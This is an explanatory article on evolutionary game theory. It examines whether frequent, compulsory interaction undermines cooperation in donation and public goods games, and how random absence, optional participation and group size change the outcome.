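# How frequent, unavoidable interaction can undermine cooperation, and what optional participation changes

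## The games, and what it means to be always in them

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread or die out in a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what everyone else does. John Maynard Smith brought it into biology from economics in the 1970s, and anthropologists, sociologists and physicists have since adopted it. The players don't need to reason. Each player carries a strategy, meets other players and receives a payoff from each meeting. Strategies that earn higher payoffs become more common, either because their carriers leave more offspring or because others copy them.

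In these games, a cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to benefit others, while a defector takes the benefit without contributing. Defectors do better in any single encounter, so it is not obvious why cooperation exists, and theorists have proposed many conditions under which it might survive. One argument is that if everyone has to play all the time, defectors never run short of cooperators to exploit, so cooperators dwindle and the average payoff falls. Whether that is right depends on the game, on who meets whom, and on what "all the time" means.

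### Two games

In the donation game, two players each decide whether to pay a cost c so that the other receives a benefit b, where b is greater than c. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates it with two men, each of whose blood contains a factor that the other lacks: giving blood costs the donor something and is worth more than that to the recipient. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs to the player choosing the row are these:

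| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, defecting earns 0 and cooperating loses 1. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases because it avoids the cost of cooperating. The benefit a player receives depends only on her partner's choice, and the cost she bears depends only on her own, so defecting earns more whatever she expects her partner to do. Yet two cooperators earn 2 each, while two defectors earn nothing. The donation game is the simplest of the prisoner's dilemmas, games in which defection earns more against either choice but both players would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

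*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) treats the public goods game as the prisoner's dilemma extended from pairs to groups. Each member may put one unit into a common pool. The pool is then multiplied by a factor r and divided equally among everyone who takes part, whether or not they contributed.

Take five players and r = 3. If all five contribute, the pool of 5 becomes 15, each player receives 3, and each is 2 better off after subtracting the contribution. Now suppose one of them keeps her unit. The pool of 4 becomes 12 and each share is 2.4, so the four contributors net 1.4 and the defector 2.4. The same arithmetic covers every other case:

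| Other players contributing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Payoff from defecting | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Contributing loses 0.4 in every column. A contributed unit grows to 3, but the contributor gets back only a fifth of that, or 0.6. In general, a player's return on her own unit is r divided by the number of participants, so contributing loses money whenever r is smaller than that number. This loss is different from the gap between the lone defector and her companions. She ends up a full unit ahead of them, but only 0.4 of that is her gain from defecting. The other 0.6 is what each of them lost because she defected.

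### From payoffs to change

A payoff table does not by itself say what a population will do. For that a model needs a rule that turns payoffs into growth, and the oldest and most common is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. Under it, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. With only two strategies, and x for the share of cooperators, it reduces to

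dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D),

where P_C and P_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when either strategy is rare and stops it altogether when one is missing. The payoff difference sets the direction.

Suppose that players of the donation game meet at random and that 90 percent of them cooperate. A cooperator meets another cooperator nine times in ten and averages 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7, while a defector averages 2.7. The population average is 1.8. Cooperators earn 0.1 less than that, so their share shrinks slowly, and defectors earn 0.9 more, so theirs grows fast. The difference P_C − P_D stays at −1 whatever the value of x, so only the growing scarcity of cooperators slows their decline. Their share drops from 90 to 10 percent in about 4.4 of the equation's time units.

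*Investment preference promotes cooperation in spatial public goods game* contains the same two-strategy equation for groups drawn at random from a very large population. With five players and r = 3, the payoff difference is −0.4, which is the loss from contributing in the second table, and the same drop takes about 11 units of time. Both games end the same way. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) write in their review, *Evolutionary game theory*, that under replicator dynamics any initial population with some defectors ends up with only defectors.

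The three reviewers also note that the equation assumes an infinitely large population, individuals who either meet at random or each play against every other, no mutations, and growth that is linear in the payoff difference. Their review is mostly about what happens when the assumption about meetings fails.

Simulations of finite populations need a rule for individuals, and many of them use the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics. A player looks at another player, often a randomly chosen neighbour, and copies that player's strategy with probability

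1 / (1 + exp(−(P_other − P_own)/K)),

where K measures noise. (Some papers write β for 1/K and call it the intensity of selection.) Equal payoffs give a probability of one half. At K = 0.1, a common setting, a neighbour who earned 0.1 more gets copied about 73 percent of the time, and one who earned a full unit more gets copied almost always. A neighbour who earned 0.1 less still has a 27 percent chance. Players therefore make mistakes, mostly small ones, and a strategy can gain ground for a while by luck.

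### Who meets whom

In a well-mixed population, everyone is equally likely to meet anyone else, so cooperators and defectors alike in effect face the population average. The payoff difference in the donation game was so simple because both kinds of player receive benefits at the same rate, and only cooperators give up some of their own payoff to provide them.

A cooperator cannot meet herself, so she has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector has. In a small population this slightly increases the defectors' payoff advantage, which *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives as c + b/(N − 1) for N players. With b = 3, c = 1 and 101 players, the advantage is 1.03 instead of 1.

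In a structured population, players interact only with their neighbours on a lattice or some other network. Offspring or imitators appear next to the players they take after, so cooperators tend to form clusters, and those in the interior interact with no defectors. Perc and colleagues report how much this can matter on a square lattice where everyone belongs to five overlapping groups of five. Cooperators survive there from about r = 3.74, whereas in a well-mixed population with groups of that size they need r above 5. But between r = 5 and r = 5.49, defectors persist on the lattice even though a well-mixed population would have eliminated them. At r = 3, as in the worked example, cooperators disappear in both.

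Such results may not hold in other models. Roca and colleagues conclude in their review that population structure has no general effect on cooperation, because the outcome depends on the game and the updating rule as well as the network. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* gives an example for networks where everyone has k neighbours. If a random player dies and the neighbours compete to fill the vacancy, cooperation prevails when b/c is greater than k. A ratio of 3 is therefore enough on a ring, where k = 2, but not on a square lattice, where k = 4. If a successful player instead reproduces first and the offspring displaces a random neighbour, defection wins whatever the ratio.

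### Three things "frequent" can mean

Papers on the frequency of interaction do not all vary the same quantity, and this alone can make their conclusions look contradictory.

Attendance is the share of rounds in which a player is active. In *Temporal interaction and its role in the evolution of cooperation*, He, Ren and colleagues (2024) make each player active in any given round with probability p, the participation rate. Over 100 rounds, a player with p = 0.3 will be active in about 30. With p = 1 she is active in every round, and the model is the ordinary public goods game on a lattice. Inactive players skip the game and also keep their strategies for that round. A player with a lower p therefore both plays and learns less often, so any effect of p in their model combines the two.

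The number of games played before strategies change is a separate quantity. Evolutionary models have one time scale for interaction and another for updating strategies, and the modeller chooses the ratio between them. *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, by Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, makes this choice explicit. In its model, s randomly chosen pairs play. One individual, picked with probability proportional to its payoff, then produces a copy that replaces a random member of the population, and all payoffs return to zero. As s grows without limit, the model approaches the textbook case in which everyone has played everyone.

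Small values of s can overturn the textbook result. One example is a harmony game, which has no conflict of interest and in which strategy 1 is the better choice against either opponent. Two players of strategy 1 earn 1 each, and two players of strategy 2 earn 0.01 each. When the strategies meet, strategy 1 earns 0.25 and strategy 2 earns 0.75. In a population of 100, strategy 1 almost always takes over once s reaches 10 or so, but at s = 1 strategy 2 usually wins, because only one pair plays before reproduction. If both members of the pair use the same strategy, that strategy reproduces whatever it earned, so the large reward for two players of strategy 1 has no effect. Payoffs matter only in mixed pairs, where strategy 2 reproduces three times out of four. The same mechanism makes defection stronger in the prisoner's dilemma, because a defector always earns more than the cooperator it meets.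 Playing fewer games between updates therefore does not by itself help cooperators, and in this model it puts them at a further disadvantage.

The remaining quantity is how often the same two players meet again. When they do, each can respond to the other's last move, and frequent meetings often help cooperation instead of harming it. A model by Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, shows that the number of rounds with one partner can be set separately from the number of partners. Each player picks m partners at random and plays an endlessly repeated game with each before considering a change of strategy. Nowak mostly sets m to 1, so a player may have only one partner but unlimited rounds, and finds no discernible difference when m rises to 100.

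The argument that constant play harms cooperators concerns whether players take part in every game and how many games they play between updates. It assumes that players cannot recognise former partners or hold the past against anyone, so evidence from long relationships between the same two players neither directly supports nor undermines it.

### Compulsory and optional play

A game is compulsory if everyone invited must play, and optional if a player may stay out. Players can miss rounds even in a compulsory game, as they do in the one used by He and colleagues, where they are absent because of a random draw or a daily timetable rather than by choice. In an optional game, staying out is a strategy that spreads or dies out depending on how much it earns compared with the others. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, by Szabó and Hauert, adds this strategy to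 the payoff table as a third row and column for loners, who decline to play and receive a small fixed payoff.

Most standard models make play compulsory, though modellers seldom state this. They more often remark on how much play they assume. According to He and colleagues, much of the work on network games has individuals interacting without interruption, and Nowak calls it the "standard convention" to calculate payoffs as if every individual had played every other. The obligation to play gets less attention because it is built into the payoff table, which has rows for cooperating and defecting but none for declining to play. Roca and colleagues do not list it among the four assumptions behind the replicator equation, and they do not need to, because the equation works just as well with three strategies as with two, and all four assumptions could hold in a population whose members were free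 not to play.

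## The argument that constant play exposes cooperators, premise by premise

The case against constant play has five steps, three of them premises and two of them conclusions.

1. The more often people play, the more often cooperators meet defectors.
2. Each of these meetings moves payoff from the cooperator to the defector.
3. Cooperators cannot refuse to play.
4. So defectors earn more than cooperators, and spread.
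5. So the average payoff falls.

The closest published result to this argument is He and colleagues' finding that playing at the maximum frequency is suboptimal. But their players have fixed neighbours, and neighbours do not appear in any of the argument's five steps. If those steps are sufficient, the argument should also hold in the simplest model, the donation game in a well-mixed population.

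### Playing less often in a well-mixed population

Suppose that a share x of a very large population cooperates. Players pair off at random in each round. Each is active with probability p, whatever her strategy, and a pair plays only if both of its members are active, which has probability p × p, or p². A cooperator pays c in every game and receives b in a share x of them. Averaged over all rounds, including those without a game, she earns p²(bx − c). A defector receives b just as often and pays nothing, so she earns p²bx. The difference is

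P_C − P_D = p²(bx − c) − p²bx = −p²c.

This is negative at every positive p, so defectors always earn more. The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = −p²c x(1 − x), which is the equation for full attendance running at p² times the speed. With b = 3, c = 1 and 90 percent cooperators, the numbers are:

| Participation rate p | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Difference | Time for cooperators to fall from 90 to 10 percent |
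|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | −1 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.675 | −0.25 | 17.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.027 | −0.01 | 439 |

If players participate only a tenth of the time, cooperators last a hundred times longer but still disappear. The decline stops only at p = 0, where nobody plays or earns anything. If inactive players also keep their strategies for the round, as in the model of He and colleagues, the decline is even slower, but it still happens.

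When everyone plays more, cooperators' meetings with defectors and with other cooperators increase by the same proportion. If 90 percent of players are cooperators, 81 percent of games are between two cooperators, 18 percent are mixed and 1 percent are between two defectors, whatever the value of p. A cooperator who stays at home half the time meets half as many defectors and half as many cooperators.

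The premise that payoff moves from one player to the other is wrong as stated. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3, so their combined payoff is 2 higher than if they had not played. Cooperators also don't fall behind because they are exploited. In every game, including those with other cooperators, a cooperator earns c less than a defector would against the same partner.

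That leaves the premise that cooperators cannot refuse, and this one does matter, provided that refusing means something more selective than being absent at random. Feng, Li and Yan (2012), in *Effect of interaction strength on the evolution of cooperation*, reduce only the meetings between cooperators and defectors and leave all the others alone. In the donation game with everyone active, suppose that cooperators accept a fraction q of their meetings with defectors. A cooperator then earns (b − c)x − qc(1 − x) and a defector earns qbx, so the difference is

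P_C − P_D = (1 − q)(b − c)x − qc.

At q = 1 this is −c, as before. At q = 1/2, with b = 3 and c = 1, it is x − 1/2, so cooperators take over if they start with more than half the population and die out if they start with less. Feng and colleagues, using slightly different payoffs, also find that the winner depends on the starting share below a critical rate of acceptance, and that defectors always win above it. Refusing to play helps cooperators only if they can recognise defectors. Random absence, which requires no recognition, does not have this effect.

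The same result holds beyond the donation game. In *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, Hauert and Miękisz (2018) let each individual play any two-player game with k random partners, then compare average payoffs, and k drops out of the equation. This is true even in the snowdrift game, where two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift and each would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Cooperators and defectors coexist in that game, in proportions that do not depend on k.

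Even one game may be enough to make cooperators decline. In the model in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024), everyone plays a single game with a random partner before anyone imitates. A player then copies a more successful one with a probability equal to the difference in their payoffs divided by the largest possible difference. As the population grows, this process approaches the replicator equation in everything but speed. The largest possible difference in the donation game is b + c, or 4 in the example, so cooperators decline at a quarter of the usual rate.

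Hauert and Miękisz do find an arrangement in which k matters. If two players also play each other before one of them decides whether to copy the other, the difference in the donation game becomes −(c + b/k). With b = 3 and c = 1, that is −1.03 for 100 partners, −1.75 for four and −4 for one. The cooperator gives a benefit to the player who may replace her, which matters more when she has few other games. Contrary to the argument, infrequent play therefore helps defectors here, as it does in *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*.

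### What happens to the average payoff

A share x of the population earns p²(bx − c) and the rest earn p²bx, so the population average is

x · p²(bx − c) + (1 − x) · p²bx = p²x(b − c).

With b = 3 and c = 1 this is 2p²x:

| Participation rate p | 90% cooperators | 50% cooperators | 10% cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

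For a given share of cooperators, x, more play always raises the average, because every game with a cooperator creates a surplus. Reading across the table, the average falls only as x falls. Full attendance yields four times as much as half attendance at the same x, so it yields less only when its share of cooperators is below a quarter of the share at half attendance.

The population that plays less does eventually earn more. Suppose two populations both start with 90 percent cooperators, one at p = 1 and the other at p = 0.5. At first, the population at p = 1 earns 1.8 per unit of time and the other earns 0.45. After about 3.6 units of time, cooperators have fallen to 20 percent in the first population and 79 percent in the second, and both populations earn about 0.39. The second earns more from then on.

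The population that always plays is ahead in total earnings at every point, although someone who looked at the two populations only after that date might conclude that constant play had made people poorer. It is ahead because it has got further through the same sequence. The half-attending population passes through the same shares of cooperators, but spends four times as long at each and earns a quarter as much per unit of time there. In the long run, the average member of either population therefore earns the same total, about 4.6. The last step of the argument is right that the average payoff falls as cooperators disappear, but in this model playing less only spreads the same earnings over a longer time.

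### More games make imitation stricter

So far, playing more often has only sped things up, and even that depends on how players compare their payoffs. If they compare averages per game, as in the model of Hauert and Miękisz, extra games do not affect the speed. The same is true of Fontanari's rule even when players add up their payoffs, because the largest possible difference grows along with the actual one. Under other rules, adding up payoffs does have an effect. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* (2013), multiplying all payoffs by a constant is the same as multiplying the strength of selection by it.

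The Fermi rule works in this way. If one player earns d more than another in an average game, then over n games the difference adds up to about nd, and the probability that the second copies the first is

1 / (1 + exp(−nd/K)).

This is the probability that a single game would give if the noise K were n times smaller. Players who add up their payoffs over more games before revising their strategies therefore make fewer mistakes about which strategy earns more.

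To see what this does to a whole population, one needs the counterpart of the replicator equation for the Fermi rule. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, derive it for very large populations:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh((P_C − P_D)/2K),

where P_C and P_D are now totals. The function tanh is close to a straight line for small differences, which is why the equation reduces to the replicator equation when selection is weak. For large differences it levels off at 1 or −1. Suppose that players in the donation game revise their strategies after every 100 rounds, that c = 1, and that K = 5, which is a lot of noise. The average number of games before a revision is 100p².

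| Participation rate p | Average games before a revision | Chance that a cooperator copies a defector she compares herself with | Time for cooperators to fall from 90 to 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 44 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 69% | 11.6 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 99.3% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 100 | almost 100% | 4.4 |

One unit of time here contains as many comparisons as there are players. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 makes cooperators disappear almost four times as fast, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 makes hardly any difference because at p = 0.5 players already copy the better strategy nearly every time.

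The table assigns every player the average total for her strategy, but in practice some players get more games or better partners than others. After a single game, a cooperator who met another cooperator has 2, while a defector who met another defector has nothing and may well copy the cooperator. When half the population cooperates, this pairing makes up a quarter of all comparisons between a cooperator and a defector. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2007) find in *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection* that random variation between individuals in the number of interactions reduces the intensity of selection. When players attend only some of the games, imitation should therefore follow payoffs less closely, because the totals are both smaller and less reliable.

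In a very large population luck of this sort evens out and defectors still win. In a small one it may not, and here the argument against constant play gets some support. The 2006 paper by Traulsen and colleagues has an example with 20 players whose payoffs amount to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus a constant. If everyone plays everyone else once, a defector ends up 21 ahead of a cooperator: she saves the cost of 19 games, and she has one more cooperator to meet. For a total difference of g, the chance that k cooperators eventually take over a population of N is

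(exp(gk/K) − 1) / (exp(gN/K) − 1).

With K = 100, selection is very weak. If every pair plays once, ten cooperators have an 11 percent chance of taking over. If a pair plays only when both members are active, and p = 0.5, only a quarter of the games take place, g falls to about 5.25, and the chance rises to 37 percent. At p = 0.1, it is 49 percent. If every pair plays ten times, the chance is less than one in a billion.

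So frequent play can harm cooperators even in a well-mixed population, by removing the luck that sometimes lets them win. Playing less restores that luck but gives them no further advantage. As play becomes rarer, their chance of winning approaches their initial share of the population and never exceeds it. That share was 50 percent here, because ten of the twenty players started as cooperators. If only two had, the chance would have approached 10 percent.

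Stricter imitation favours whichever strategy earns more, which need not be defection. In Nowak's model, pairs play repeatedly and can respond to each other's moves, and players add up their payoffs over all their games. The population reaches high payoffs over a broad range of selection intensities, and it loses efficiency in some games only when selection is extremely strong.

### What would let frequency decide the outcome

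If everyone plays twice as often and nothing else changes, both strategies' payoffs double, so the strategy that earned more still earns more. Frequency can change which strategy wins in a large population only if some part of the payoff doesn't grow in proportion to the number of games, or if the mix of partners changes.

Frequent play can make cooperation the worse choice when cooperators receive a reward only once per period, because they bear the cost of cooperating in every game. *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation* (Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer, 2026) models such a reward. Each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with a number of random partners per period and adds up the payoffs, and a government pays a bonus to those it identifies as cooperators. Without the bonus, defecting yields a higher payoff however many partners there are. The bonus needed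 to make cooperating equally attractive grows in proportion to the number of partners. In the donation game, if the government never misidentifies anyone, this bonus equals c, the cost of cooperating, times the number of games. With c = 1, a bonus of 6 is more than enough for people who play four games per period but too little for people who play ten.

Four other conditions might have a similar effect without a government. One is that people play in large groups. In a public goods game, the number of players who take part determines how many share the pool, and therefore how much of her own contribution each contributor gets back. This number can't vary in a two-player game, which happens only if both players take part. In *Evolution of Cooperation in Public Goods Games with Stochastic Opting-Out* (2017), a higher chance of not participating makes cooperation easier. But in the two-player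 version, when players' tendencies to take part and to cooperate can evolve, selection pushes them either to defect whenever they play or to stop playing.

Players may instead have fixed neighbours. Cooperators can then form clusters, and a player's absence affects particular neighbours rather than reducing everyone's number of games equally.

Players may also differ in how many games they play. If each game carries a participation fee f, cooperators earn p²(bx − c − f) and defectors earn p²(bx − f), so the difference is still −p²c. The fee cancels only because both play equally often. It need not cancel on a network where some players have many more neighbours than others, and there it also matters whether players add up their payoffs or average them. Well-connected players can earn more than others just by collecting many small payoffs, as *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with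 Heterogeneous Structures* points out, and averaging removes this advantage.

Differences in how often players are active can also hurt cooperators. In *Dynamic instability of cooperation due to diverse activity patterns* (2015), each player has her own probability of being active, and inactive players earn nothing and cannot pass on their strategies. When activity is unrelated to how many neighbours a player has, cooperation on scale-free networks (where a few players have very many neighbours) is less common than in the ordinary game. Inactivity keeps defectors from exploiting anyone, but it also sets off cascading failures of cooperation, and the first effect makes up for the second only in special circumstances.

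The last condition is that players can refuse, either by turning down particular partners, as in the model of Feng and colleagues, or by declining the game altogether and living on a small fixed income, as loners do. A loner needs an income that does not depend on other players, but she does not need to know whom she would have met. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an income of 0.5 is better than cooperating whenever fewer than half of the others cooperate.

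## Why full attendance makes contributing unprofitable in groups

When one of five players misses a public goods game, the other four still play and divide the pool among themselves. Absence therefore changes how much players get back from their own contributions.

Contributing one unit in a group of S gains r/S − 1. With r = 3:

| Participants S | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to the contributor | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
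| Net gain from contributing | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.4 |

Full attendance maximizes group size, which minimizes the return a contributor gets from their own contribution. In the donation game, playing more often only made the cooperators' decline faster or more certain. In group games, full attendance can make an otherwise profitable contribution unprofitable, even in a very large well-mixed population.

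### Averaging over groups of uncertain size

Players usually have to choose a strategy before they know who will turn up. Suppose N players receive an invitation and each stays away with probability z = 1 − p, regardless of strategy, where p is the participation rate. A player who turns up alone cannot play. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001) calculate what contributing is worth on average under these conditions in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*. In their model, z is the share of loners in the population, but the calculation is the same for players who are absent by chance.

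For a player who attends, the probability that exactly S − 1 of the other N − 1 attend too is

C(N − 1, S − 1) (1 − z)^(S−1) z^(N−S),

where C(N − 1, S − 1) is the number of ways to choose S − 1 people from N − 1. The average gain from contributing is the sum of this probability times r/S − 1, over all group sizes from 2 to N. The only awkward part is the division by S, and since C(N − 1, S − 1)/S equals C(N, S)/N, the average of 1/S over all sizes from 1 to N comes to (1 − z^N)/(N(1 − z)). Multiplying this by r and subtracting 1 gives the average gain as if a lone player could also play. She would gain r − 1, and she is alone with probability z^(N−1), so subtracting that case leaves

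P_C − P_D = (r/N)(1 − z^N)/(1 − z) − 1 − (r − 1)z^(N−1).

With N = 5 and r = 3, the advantage is −0.4 at z = 0, as it should be. At higher rates of absence it depends on how often each group size occurs:

| Participants, including the player herself | Gain from contributing | Probability at z = 0.4 | Probability at z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no game) | 0 | 2.6% | 6.25% |
| 2 | +0.5 | 15.4% | 25% |
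| 3 | 0 | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| 4 | −0.25 | 34.6% | 25% |
| 5 | −0.4 | 13.0% | 6.25% |
| **Average gain** | | **−0.06** | **+0.04** |

The sign changes at about z = 0.46. *Volunteering in Public Goods games* (Hauert, 2005) gives the rule of thumb that cooperating is profitable once the typical group is smaller than r. This is roughly right, but it depends on how the typical size is measured. At z = 0.46, the average turnout is 2.7, while a player who gets a game is in a group of 3.3 on average, including herself. Contributing can break even when groups average slightly more than r players because a contributor gains more in a pair than she loses in a group of four.

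Absence cannot make contributing profitable if r is 2 or less, because even in the smallest possible game, with two players, a contributor gets back r/2 from her own unit, which is at most what she put in. If r is above 2, she gets back more than she put in when only two people play, and when absence is common enough, nearly all games have two players. Hauert and colleagues prove that when r is above 2, the advantage changes sign at exactly one value of z.

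That value is higher when more people are invited, as Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004) also note in *The Dynamics of Public Goods*. With r = 3, it is 0.46 for five players, 0.76 for ten and 0.89 for twenty. The average turnout at these points changes much less, from 2.7 to 2.4 to 2.3. The number of people who take part matters more than the number invited.

### What absence does to average payoffs

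The formula does not contain the share of cooperators. If z stays fixed, one strategy therefore has the advantage at every stage and eventually takes over the whole population. (If z is the share of loners, it changes with their success, and the three strategies can follow one another in cycles.) Assuming that absent players earn nothing, the long-run results for N = 5 and r = 3 are these:

| Probability of absence z | Advantage of cooperating, per round attended | Strategy that takes over | Average payoff per round in the long run |
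|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | Defection | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.25 | Defection | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | Defection | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.04 | Cooperation | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | +0.12 | Cooperation | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | +0.20 | Cooperation | 0.24 |

In this game, constant play lowers a population's long-run payoff. A population that attends half the time ends up with 0.94 per round, while one that always attends ends up with nothing. More absence helps only until cooperation becomes profitable. Beyond that point, further absence just cancels or shrinks games between cooperators. The best long-run payoff is about 1.03, at an absence rate just above 0.46. This is still only half of what players would earn if they all attended and contributed.

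The improvement can also be slow. At z = 0.5, cooperators take about 234 of the replicator equation's time units to grow from 10 to 90 percent of the population, compared with 11 to fall from 90 to 10 percent at full attendance.

### How cooperators can trail in every group and still spread

Even in a small group, a defector earns more than the cooperators she plays with. When a cooperator and a defector form a pair and r = 3, the cooperator's contribution of 1 becomes 3, and each player gets 1.5. The cooperator is left with 0.5 after subtracting her contribution, so the defector is ahead by 1, as she would be in a group of any size. Since strategies spread according to their payoffs, it may seem that defectors should still win.

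A difference that holds within every group can reverse in the average over all groups, which is known as Simpson's paradox. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) illustrates this with two groups of ten, where contributions are multiplied by r = 5. Group A has eight cooperators, so its pool is 40 and each member's share is 4. Group B has two, so its pool is 10 and each share is 1.

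| | Group A: 8 cooperators, 2 defectors | Group B: 2 cooperators, 8 defectors | Average over both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's payoff | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Defector's payoff | 4 | 1 | 1.6 |

Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in each group, but eight of the ten cooperators are in the rich group and eight of the ten defectors are in the poor one.

In this example someone has sorted the players. With groups of ten and r = 5, a contribution returns only half a unit to the contributor, so random grouping in a large population would leave cooperators behind on average. Small groups can produce the reversal without any sorting. Suppose players form random pairs, r = 3 and half of them cooperate. A cooperator earns 2 with another cooperator and 0.5 with a defector, for an average of 1.25. A defector earns 1.5 with a cooperator and nothing with another defector, for an average of 0.75.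 Cooperators earn more on average because a cooperator's pair always has at least one contribution, while a defector's pair has one only if her partner contributes. In a group of five, a cooperator still guarantees one contribution, but she gets back less of it than she put in.

For this to help cooperators, players must compare themselves with people outside the group they have just played in. If they copied only members of that group, they would never see a cooperator doing better than a defector. But the comparison does not have to extend to the whole population. *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen, 2025) models two large populations that supply players for the same games but imitate only their own members, and the same payoff formula applies to both.

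### Random absence in a finite population

In *Evolution of Cooperation in Public Goods Games with Stochastic Opting-Out*, Ginsberg and Fu study players who miss games through circumstances such as illness or a flooded road. N players are invited at random from a well-mixed population of M. Each misses the game with probability z, whether she cooperates or defects. Anyone who misses it, or turns up alone, receives a fixed payoff σ. Players then compare their expected payoffs and imitate one another by the Fermi rule.

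Cooperators and defectors receive σ equally often, so it drops out of the comparison. Writing A(z) for the advantage of cooperating in an infinite population, one can put Ginsberg and Fu's result as

P_C − P_D = (1 − z) { A(z) − [r/(M − 1)] [1 − (1 − z^N)/(N(1 − z))] }.

The factor 1 − z appears because the average covers all invitations, including those a player misses. The other new term is the small disadvantage cooperators have in any finite population because they cannot meet themselves. With N = 5, r = 3 and z = 0.5, A(z) is 0.0375 and this disadvantage is 1.8375/(M − 1), which equals 0.0375 when M = 50. Half attendance therefore favours cooperators only in populations larger than 50.

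Even above that size, the advantage can be small. In a population of 100, with K = 1 in the Fermi rule, a single cooperator among defectors has a 1.5 percent chance of eventually taking over, while a single defector among cooperators has a 0.6 percent chance. Either would have a 1 percent chance if luck alone decided the outcome.

Ginsberg and Fu's condition is that r must exceed a threshold. As z rises, this threshold falls steadily from N(M − 1)/(M − N) at full attendance towards 2(M − 1)/(M − 2) when almost nobody comes. For groups of five from a population of 100, it falls from 5.21 towards 2.02. If M equals N, everyone belongs to the same group, and at full attendance no value of r is large enough. Defectors then always earn one unit more than cooperators, who have no other groups in which to make up the difference.

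Cooperation requires a higher r when absence is random than in a compulsory game with the same average group size. With five invitations, z = 0.5 and a very large population, the average turnout is 2.5. If the group could always have exactly that size, cooperation would need r above 2.5. With random turnout, it needs r above 2.88. The average includes occasions when nobody or only one person comes, which give cooperators no advantage. A full group also counts only once in the average, although five people experience it.

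Groups can also shrink because fewer individuals are around, even if nobody declines to take part or falls ill. In the model in *Ecological feedback on diffusion dynamics*, up to N individuals can meet, and the number who do depends on population density. At low density, groups are smaller, so a cooperator gets back more of her own contribution.

### Where smaller groups stop helping

In a game for two, any absence cancels the game, and the formula for a very large population reduces to

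P_C − P_D = (r/2 − 1)(1 − z).

Absence makes the difference smaller but never changes its sign. Multiplying it by 1 − z again, to account for the player's own attendance, gives the factor p² that slowed the cooperators' decline in the donation game. Ginsberg and Fu find the same factor in the speed at which players drift towards defection in their two-player version.

The effect also depends on only the people who attend sharing the good. If those who stay away also receive a share, the pool is always divided among all N people. With N = 5 and r = 3, a contributor then loses 0.4 by contributing, however few people attend.

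Other ways of sharing remove the effect even when absent players get nothing. In *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation* (2013), each contribution goes only to the other participants, so a contributor would always earn more by withholding it, whatever the group's size or the value of r. *Cooperation in public goods games* (2017) describes another option, which is to adjust r to the number of participants so that r/S stays the same. If r/S is below 1, contributing then loses money in small groups as well as large ones.

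Some goods need more than one contributor. In *Competition of tolerant strategies in the spatial public goods game* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2016), the pool is multiplied only if at least two players contribute. Under that rule, with r = 3, a player in a pair gains 1.5 by contributing if the partner also contributes and loses 0.5 if the partner does not, compared with not contributing. If players pair off at random, contributing is profitable only when more than a quarter of the population cooperates. Small groups would then help established cooperators but not the first few.

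Experiments only partly support the idea that people cooperate more in smaller groups. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) describes a public goods game in which a contributor got back half of her contribution in groups of both 4 and 40. More people contributed in the larger groups. Keeping the return at one half meant raising r from 2 to 20, so each contribution produced a far larger total benefit in the larger group at the same cost to the contributor. In another game, where cooperating cost $0.10 and produced a benefit of $0.30, fewer people cooperated in groups of eleven than in pairs. *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* relates the difference between these results to the benefit of full cooperation, which grows with group size in the first game and stays constant in the second.

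The public goods comparison separates the effect of group size from that of r/S, so it does not test whether people respond to a larger return on their own contribution. Evidence on that is mixed. *Smaller Saami Herding Groups Cooperate More in a Public Goods Experiment* reports the result stated in its title. It also cites field experiments in which larger groups cooperated more, and Balliet and Lange's meta-analysis of games in 18 countries, which found no statistically significant effect of group size.

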